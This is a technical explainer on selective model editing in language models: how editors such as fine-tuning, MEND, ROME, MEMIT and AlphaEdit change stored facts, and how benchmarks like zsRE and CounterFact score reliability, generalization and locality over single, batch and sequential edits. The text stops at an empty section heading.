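# Selective model editing for language models and how it is benchmarked

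## What a selective edit is and how it is scored

Model editing methods change one fact or behaviour of a trained language model without retraining it. A language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, where they can't simply be looked up. Some of these facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that still names Joe Biden as the current US president in 2025. An edit is a requested change to a fact or behaviour, usually a prompt paired with the answer the model should now give, and an editor is the method that makes the change. An edit is selective if it takes effect on the inputs it is meant for and on no others.

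The obvious alternative to editing a model is to retrain it on corrected data. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) points out that few groups can afford to retrain a large model. Retraining may also change the model's other predictions. The paper argues that a model in production should keep these, because its owners may have analysed and tested them at length.

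A cheaper alternative is to write the new fact into the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the prompt must include the fact for every query that depends on it, and with thousands of facts, another system has to choose which ones to include. An edit to the weights needs no lookup, but it is an open question whether that convenience outweighs the drawbacks. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, found that editors which change weights perform poorly under realistic conditions, and that reasoning over facts in the context seems more robust. For a handful of facts, the prompt is probably the better choice. Editing is also useful for studying how models work. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built their editor, ROME, to test how models store facts, not for large-scale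 updating.

### Hidden states and the MLP layer as a memory

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, every layer holds a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Meng and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $i$ is the token and $l$ the layer. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Both terms add to the hidden state and neither replaces it. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token, so a change to a hidden state anywhere along the way can change the answer.

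Most editors intervene at the MLP layer, because its formula resembles a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, leave out the bias terms and write it as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first weight matrix is a key. The inner product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches that key, and the function $f$ turns the match into a coefficient. The layer multiplies the corresponding value $v_i$ by this coefficient and adds the result to its output. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

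The algebra applies to any two-layer network, so Geva and colleagues checked whether the keys and values were interpretable. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in its key's strongest passage at most about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare.

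A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single slot that an editor could overwrite, so Meng and colleagues use a looser version of the idea, in which the key is the whole vector of coefficients and the second weight matrix as a whole maps keys to values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the row-by-row reading and compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split hidden states into readable features.

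### The edit, its scope and the three scores

An edit is a pair $(x_e, y_e)$ of a prompt and its new answer. The editor takes a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and returns an edited model $f_{\theta'}$. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small question-answering model that named the Dallas Mavericks as the basketball player LeBron James's team. The edit changed this answer to the LA Lakers. Five questions show what a good edit should and should not do.

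| Question put to the edited model | Should the answer change? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What basketball team does LeBron James play on? | Yes, to the Lakers | Reliability |
| Which team is LeBron James a player for? | Yes, to the Lakers | Generalization |
| Where was LeBron James born? | No | Locality |
| What team does Stephen Curry play for? | No | Locality |
| Who are LeBron James's teammates? | Yes, to other Lakers players | Portability |

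The scope of the edit is the set of inputs on which the output should change. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) writes $I(x_e, y_e)$ for the inputs in scope and $O(x_e, y_e)$ for those out of scope. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, state the requirement on an edit in a form that, for a single edit, comes to

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in I(x_e, y_e) \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \in O(x_e, y_e) \end{cases}$$

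The question about teammates fits neither line, since its answer should change, but not to "the LA Lakers". Most tests reduce the scope to the prompt and its equivalence neighbourhood $N(x_e, y_e)$, the rewordings that have the same answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their test data. A separate score, portability, covers questions whose answers follow from the new fact.

The three standard scores are averages over a test set:

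$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e, y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \in N(x_e, y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O(x_e, y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each score is the share of test questions for which the statement is true. Locality compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, not with the correct answers. If the unedited model wrongly gave Chicago as James's birthplace, the edited model should still do so.

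Reliability, generalization and locality need to be read together, because a model that answered "the LA Lakers" to every question would score perfectly on the first two, and an unedited model would score perfectly on the third. Papers therefore report all three, though often under other names. De Cao and colleagues call them success rate, equivalence accuracy and retain accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues combine reliability and generalization into "edit success" and measure damage as "drawdown", the loss of performance on other data.

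Papers also count successes differently. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) defines generalization by exact match with the whole answer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) scores reliability as the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first. For locality, it checks the model's original predictions against its five top-ranked tokens after the edit.

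An evaluator can score answers longer than one token with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checking only the next one. To score "the LA Lakers", the evaluator supplies "the LA" and checks whether the model continues with "Lakers", even if the model would have begun its own answer with "Dallas". Mitchell and colleagues used teacher forcing to estimate their locality measure for question answering, at each token of a reference answer. He and colleagues instead let their edited models generate freely, because a person using the model doesn't supply the correct earlier tokens.

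### Address and write

Every edit has an address, which is the set of hidden states it changes, and a write, which is the change they receive. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for editors that act directly on hidden states. A decision mechanism determines whether an edit applies. If one does, a perturbation mechanism replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + \Delta h$. Otherwise, $h$ stays the same.

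Editors that change weights make the same two choices less visibly. Suppose $a$ is the vector of coefficients inside an MLP layer and the editor adds $\Delta W$ to the second weight matrix. As Liu and colleagues note, the layer's output then changes by $\Delta h = \Delta W a$, so a change to the weights is also a change to the hidden state. The simplest useful case is a rank-one change, $\Delta W = w k^\top$, which gives

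$$\Delta h = w\,(k \cdot a)$$

Here $w$ is the write and $k$ sets the address. Every token whose coefficients overlap with $k$ receives some amount of $w$, in proportion to the inner product. The name "LeBron James" is likely to produce similar coefficients in a question about his team and a question about his birthplace, so the edit will probably reach both. Locality then depends on whether the later layers' output stays the same when the question is about something else. An editor can avoid this by adding a gate, which is a rule or small network that determines whether the edit applies and leaves the hidden state unchanged if it doesn't. The gate will sometimes make mistakes, either skipping an edit that should apply or applying one that shouldn't.

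### What zsRE and CounterFact contain

zsRE and CounterFact have been the usual test datasets since the early work on editing, and 2026 papers such as *SCAN* and *MetaKE* still use both. The name zsRE stands for zero-shot relation extraction, a task unrelated to editing. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues set out to extract facts from text by asking questions about it. They collected 1,192 question templates for 120 relations from crowd workers and combined them with facts from Wikidata, a public database, to produce more than 30 million examples.

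De Cao and colleagues turned this material into an editing test. They trained a question-answering model on it and took as new answers the candidates that the model had ranked below its first choice. For rewordings they used back-translation, in which a program translates a question into another language and back again. They also had rewordings written by people, and edited models did better on those. Their guess was that the automatic versions sometimes lost the meaning or read badly. Mitchell and colleagues added an unrelated question to each record as a check on locality. One of their records has these parts:

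- Edit: "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", with the new answer South America.
- Rewording: "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?"
- Unrelated question: which fictional work the character Dennis Rickman belongs to (*EastEnders*).

Several versions of the dataset are called zsRE. In the version Meng and colleagues used, the new answers are true. A typical record sets the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service to 1958. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) describes a widely used set of 1,038 records with counterfactual answers, and adds a portability question to each. Some questions in that set occur more than once with different answers, so an editor that has to hold all the edits at once cannot satisfy every record. Removing the conflicts leaves 743 records.

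Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too easy in two respects. Its new answers were often ones the model already considered likely, and its unrelated questions were so remote from the edit that almost no editor could disturb them. They started from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation. For each fact they drew a false answer of the same type, which the model usually considered less likely than the true one. They then searched Wikidata for other subjects that share the original true answer. The result has 21,919 records. One of them moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

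- Edit: "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", with the new completion Glasgow.
- Rewordings (two per record): for example, "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- Neighbourhood prompts (ten per record): the same statement about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. The answer should remain Ankara.
- Generation prompts: openings such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", which show whether longer text agrees with the edit.

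An editor can look harmless on zsRE and still change the facts about half of a subject's neighbours, which CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can detect. On zsRE, every editor that Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, left accuracy on the unrelated question between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, the unedited model answered 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 40.4%. But CounterFact's neighbours are always other subjects with the same relation, so these prompts don't test other facts about the edited subject. The equivalent test for LeBron James would ask about other Mavericks players and never about his birthplace.

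The original CounterFact also uses a weaker test of success than the formulas above. It counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more likely than both. The overall score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality, which is low if any of them is low.

The two datasets also differ in format. Most zsRE prompts are questions, whereas CounterFact prompts are sentences to complete. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) took facts that ROME had successfully edited into GPT-2 XL in the zsRE format and tested them as sentence completions. The new fact failed to appear 70% of the time. A high zsRE score on a base model not trained to answer questions may therefore partly measure how well the model has learned to respond to a question. A third benchmark,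 KnowEdit, comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), along with EasyEdit, a toolkit for running editors.

### Single, batch and sequential editing

In single editing, the evaluator makes one edit, scores the model, restores the original weights and moves on to the next record. This shows what one edit does by itself, but someone maintaining a real model would want to keep the corrections. In batch editing the editor makes many changes in one update. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, it makes them one after another on the same model:

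$$f_{\theta_i} = K\big(f_{\theta_{i-1}}, (x_{e_i}, y_{e_i})\big)$$

where $K$ is the editor and $i$ counts the edits. The LeBron James edit was part of such a sequence, though a very short one, after an edit that moved the footballer Lionel Messi to Paris Saint-Germain.

Sequential editing is the hardest of the three because each edit must succeed on a model that earlier edits have already altered, without undoing them. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to repeatedly adding update matrices to the same weights. The sum grows and becomes numerically unstable, which harms both the edits and the model's general abilities. Liu and colleagues ran 3,000 sequential edits and found that existing methods deteriorated until the model collapsed, while their own method remained effective. Xu and colleagues define locality by comparing each model with the one just before it, so a drift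 too small to notice at any single step could still add up over thousands of edits.

### Fine-tuning and MEND

Fine-tuning, the simplest editor, trains the model a little more on the edit alone. Each step computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$ and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it, and the steps repeat until the model gives the new answer. De Cao and colleagues allowed at most 100 steps. Fine-tuning almost always succeeds on the prompt itself, but its effects on other prompts are hard to control. When they fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model, every edit succeeded, but the model kept only 67.6% of its other predictions. Fine-tuning only the first layer raised this to 91.4%. However, when they fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, it gave the new answer for only 42.2% of reworded prompts.

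A common variant, FT+L, limits how much each weight can change. De Cao and colleagues doubted that this would improve locality much, because a tiny change in the weights can produce a large change in the output.

MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues introduced, starts from the same gradient but passes it through small trained networks before applying it. For one token, the gradient for an MLP weight matrix is a rank-one product $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. In the terms used above, fine-tuning writes along $\delta$ at the address $u$, and that address includes everything the edit prompt has in common with other prompts. MEND's networks take $u$ and $\delta$ and return altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, so they can adjust both the address and the write. The new weights are

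$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^\top$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$, summed over the tokens of the edit. Working with the two vectors keeps the problem small: for a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the network reads $2d$ numbers instead of $d^2$. Its training loss combines the model's error on a reworded prompt with the change in its predictions on a randomly chosen unrelated input.

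Once trained, MEND is fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives 98 seconds for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where ROME took more than 12 hours. Speed did not bring selectivity, as the results of Meng and colleagues on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL show (all figures in per cent):

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
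| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |

FT+L protects the neighbours, but about half of the rewordings no longer follow the edit. With the version of MEND trained on CounterFact, nearly every rewording follows the edit, but so does nearly every neighbour. Mitchell and colleagues had seen the same failure on a smaller scale. After an edit that made Opel the manufacturer of the Astra, their model also attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. They blamed the random choice of unrelated inputs in training, which rarely gave MEND a close neighbour to learn from.

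MEND has trouble with long sequences of edits as well. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that MEND's networks learn to edit one particular set of weights, and that they gradually stop working as edits change those weights. A successor, MALMEN, can make thousands of edits in one batch.

Fine-tuning is still used as a baseline and as a starting point for new editors, but it is still weak on locality. In *KLOD*'s (2026) comparisons, two recent fine-tuning editors, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, reach high reliability and generalization, but their locality collapses on CounterFact. KLOD's own editor, designed to preserve the model's other predictions, reaches 99.9% reliability and 86.5% locality on zsRE with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but generalizes slightly less well than the best fine-tuning methods.

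## ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: confining an edit through the shape of the weight change

In fine-tuning and MEND, a gradient determines which inputs an edit affects, so the edit also affects other prompts that have something in common with the edited one. Locate-then-edit methods choose those inputs directly. They pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and compute a weight change there that gives one key a new value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. ROME does this for one fact at a time, MEMIT for thousands in one batch, and AlphaEdit for edits that arrive in sequence. All three change only $W$, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer.

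### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the experiment that Meng and colleagues used to find the layer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the model usually loses the answer.
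3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLP layers, which recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

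Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. Their measurement is coarser than this suggests, because restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect and they instead restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) object that this method credits the effect of all ten layers to the middle one.

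### ROME: one key and one value

To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in a model, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The key $k_*$ is the vector of coefficients inside the MLP layer at the last token of the subject's name. This vector varies a little with the preceding words, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name.

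ROME finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output vector at that token until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

The last step writes the pair into the weights. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for new weights $\hat W$ that

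$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that the old weights fit the old pairs as well as possible, which means $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing $C = KK^\top$, leaves

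$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance term (without subtracting the mean), which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its role is easiest to see from what the update does to some other key $k$:

$$\Delta h = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

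The first factor is the write, and the fraction is the share of it that $k$ receives, which is 1 for the edited key. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the share would depend only on the ordinary inner product with $k_*$. The inverse of $C$ shrinks the directions that many keys use, so overlap with $k_*$ in those directions has little effect on the share, while overlap in rare directions still matters.

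Among all updates that give $k_*$ its new value, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys. The update can still have a large effect on an individual key if the Wikipedia sample contains few keys like it.

On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100.0% reliability, 96.4% generalization and 75.4% locality, close to the unedited model's 78.1% locality. Neither fine-tuning nor MEND achieved both high generalization and high locality. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several wordings, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. After the same edit with MEND, the model also described Millikan as a medical scientist.

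Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after edits with ROME and with FT+L. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the edit, but they found it somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. All of these results are for single edits, and the CounterFact scores do not measure what the model would write if it answered freely.

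### A worked example with two keys

Suppose keys have two components and $W$ is the identity matrix, so each key's value equals the key. The edit changes the value of $k_* = (1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, so the write is $(0, 2)$. A second key, $k_2$, should keep its value.

First let $k_2 = (0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to $k_*$. Even the plain update, with $C$ equal to the identity, leaves it alone:

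$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now let $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose inner product with $k_*$ is 0.6. The same update gives $\Delta W k_2 = (0, 1.2)$, which is 60% of the change at $k_*$. The value for $k_2$ therefore moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.6, 2.0)$.

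The covariance term reduces this. Suppose the sampled text contains $k_2$ nine times, along with a thin, even spread of other keys, so that $C = I + 9k_2k_2^\top$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.676, -0.432)$, and dividing by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 0.676$ gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.639 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W k_2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

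The edited key still receives the whole write, but $k_2$ now receives only 8.9% of it, because the address has turned away from $k_2$.

This protection has two drawbacks. A key at $(0, 1)$, which the plain update would not touch, now receives −64% of the write, so some of the disturbance has moved to keys that the sample rarely contains. The address is also longer, which makes the weight change larger. To write nothing to $k_2$ and still deliver the full write to $k_*$, the address would have to be $(1, -0.75)$, with length 1.25 instead of 1. Separating more similar keys takes an even larger weight change. If the inner product between the two keys were 0.99, the length would be about 7.

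### MEMIT: thousands of edits in one batch

MEMIT, the editor from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stacks all the new keys and values into matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$ and drops the requirement that each edit succeed exactly. It minimizes the error on new and old pairs together:

$$\|(W + \Delta W)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W + \Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

Here $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the keys and values to preserve. Setting the derivative to zero, and again assuming that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible, gives the closed form

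$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The matrix $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with a hard constraint in ROME and a least-squares error in MEMIT. For a single edit, the two updates point in the same direction. If both use $C_0$, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. MEMIT's update is therefore smaller than ROME's, and it shrinks further as the old keys are given more weight.

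MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After updating each layer, MEMIT recomputes the keys, because the update alters the inputs to the layers above.

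The original results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J are as follows (all figures in per cent):

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's three scores are near 50%, which is what a model would get by choosing at random between the old and new answers. By this point MEND had almost no effect on the model. The comparison favours MEMIT in one respect, because MEMIT made its edits in a single batch while ROME made them one at a time.

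### AlphaEdit: projecting onto the null space

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces MEMIT's penalty on changing the layer's outputs for preserved keys with a hard constraint. It requires every row of the weight change to lie in the null space of the preserved keys $K_0$, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. Then $\Delta W K_0 = 0$, so the layer's output for these keys cannot change.

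To find this space, AlphaEdit collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and splits $K_0K_0^\top$ into eigenvectors. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no preserved key uses. In practice hardly any are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, places them in a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$. It then minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

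where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term limits the size of the change and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution, which AlphaEdit adds to $W$, is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes ROME and AlphaEdit as opposite extremes of MEMIT. MEMIT's objective turns into ROME's if the new pairs get infinite weight, and it confines the update to the null space, as AlphaEdit does, if the old pairs do.

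Applied to the two-key example, with $k_2$ as the only key for AlphaEdit to preserve, the four updates deliver these shares of the write (in per cent):

| Update | $k_*$, orthogonal case | $k_2$, orthogonal case | $k_*$, overlapping case | $k_2$, overlapping case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| ROME | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.9 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 0 | 40 | 3.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 50 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

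MEMIT and AlphaEdit make only part of the intended change because their objectives include a penalty that limits the edit. The fraction they achieve depends on the norm of the keys. If the norm of $k_*$ were ten times as large, both would achieve more than 98% of the change.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (all figures in per cent):

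| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

The advantage depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT still had 98.6% reliability and 63.6% locality after the same number of edits. AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3 still fell by more than 21 points, even though the projection is meant to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The projection's guarantee applies only to the sampled keys at the edited layers, and only up to the eigenvalue threshold, so it probably doesn't fully cover the keys of CounterFact's neighbours.

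### No component decides whether the edit applies

The address is implicit in all three methods. None has a gate that checks whether a prompt is related to the edit, so there is no yes-or-no decision to log or correct. Each token receives a share of the write, and that share can be negative, as the example shows.

The key also identifies a subject better than it identifies a fact, which is why an edit to LeBron James's team affects prompts about his birthplace. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so when a prompt begins with his name, the key computed at the end of the name is the same whichever fact follows. The covariance and null-space terms only separate keys that differ, so only the choice of $v_*$ can keep the two facts apart.

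### Why long edit sequences break these models

ROME performed well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits but was already degrading at 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to the same model, one fact at a time, and found that locality declined continuously. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, and single destabilizing edits damaged ROME more. Part of ROME's instability came from using the averaged key inconsistently in its formula. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, describe a corrected version, R-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout and is more stable as a result.

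Liu, Liu and colleagues trace the remaining collapse to the growth of the weights. On Llama 3, with one edit per step, they found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, which is where the test by Fang and colleagues stopped. Batch editing still worked at 10,000. They then derived upper limits on the norm (overall size) of the edited matrix after $t$ edits:

- An editor that ignores its earlier edits, such as MEMIT, can add up to a fixed amount at every step, so the limit grows in proportion to $t$.
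- An editor that includes the keys of earlier edits in the inverse matrix, as AlphaEdit does, takes smaller and smaller steps. After $t$ edits the inverse has shrunk roughly as $1/t$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows like $\log t$.
- A batch editor adds up $t$ writes but multiplies the total by an inverse that has shrunk as $1/t$, so its limit does not depend on $t$.

These limits rank the editors correctly, but they don't fully explain the collapse. At 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit on growth is only about ten times the constant one. The proof also assumes that keys and writes stay within a fixed size. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights, which is how the norm can explode just before a model fails. Plausibly, interference between edits enlarges the weights, and larger weights then produce larger keys and writes.

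Their remedy is a sequential update that arrives at the batch solution after every step. Rearranged, it reads

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\big(r_{j+1} - (W_j - W_0)k_{j+1}\big)\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where $r_{j+1}$ is the write that the original weights $W_0$ would need, $\lambda_1$ is the weight on new edits, and $A_{j+1}$ accumulates the covariance of the preserved keys and of every edited key so far. The term $(W_j - W_0)k_{j+1}$ is whatever earlier edits already add at the new key. By subtracting it, the editor avoids writing on top of their interference. The equivalence is exact for one edited layer, or for several layers with independent targets, but not for MEMIT's usual scheme, in which changes to one layer alter the keys of the next.

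With this update, MEMIT made 10,000 sequential edits to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset and edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |

General ability hardly declined. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 72.5% after the first 1,000 CounterFact edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. But locality on CounterFact, which measures whether the model keeps its original output for unrelated inputs, was already at 11.3% after 1,000 edits. A model can evidently remain stable without its edits being selective, though the results start at 1,000 edits and so don't show when the loss of locality happened.

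#### Normalizing the updates

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, looked for what the most durable recent editors have in common. To build each update, editors such as UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN combine a hidden state and a gradient into one vector $z$ and standardize it as $(z - m)/\sigma$, where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalization. When they removed it on Llama 3, performance collapsed immediately. The runs were 20,000 edits long for UltraEdit and RLEdit and 2,000 for MALMEN.

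Ma and colleagues also ran the second half of an edit sequence with and without the first half, and the later edits succeeded more often when the earlier ones had come first. They argue that each edit improves the running estimates, and that better estimates yield updates that are bounded in size and nearly orthogonal to one another, so the updates interfere less. Their proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less as editing continues, which is close to assuming that the model remains stable. They checked this assumption indirectly and found that the drift of their running estimates fell quickly. Their editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase of preliminary edits and normalizes correlations between components as well as their individual scales.

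#### A null space without sample text

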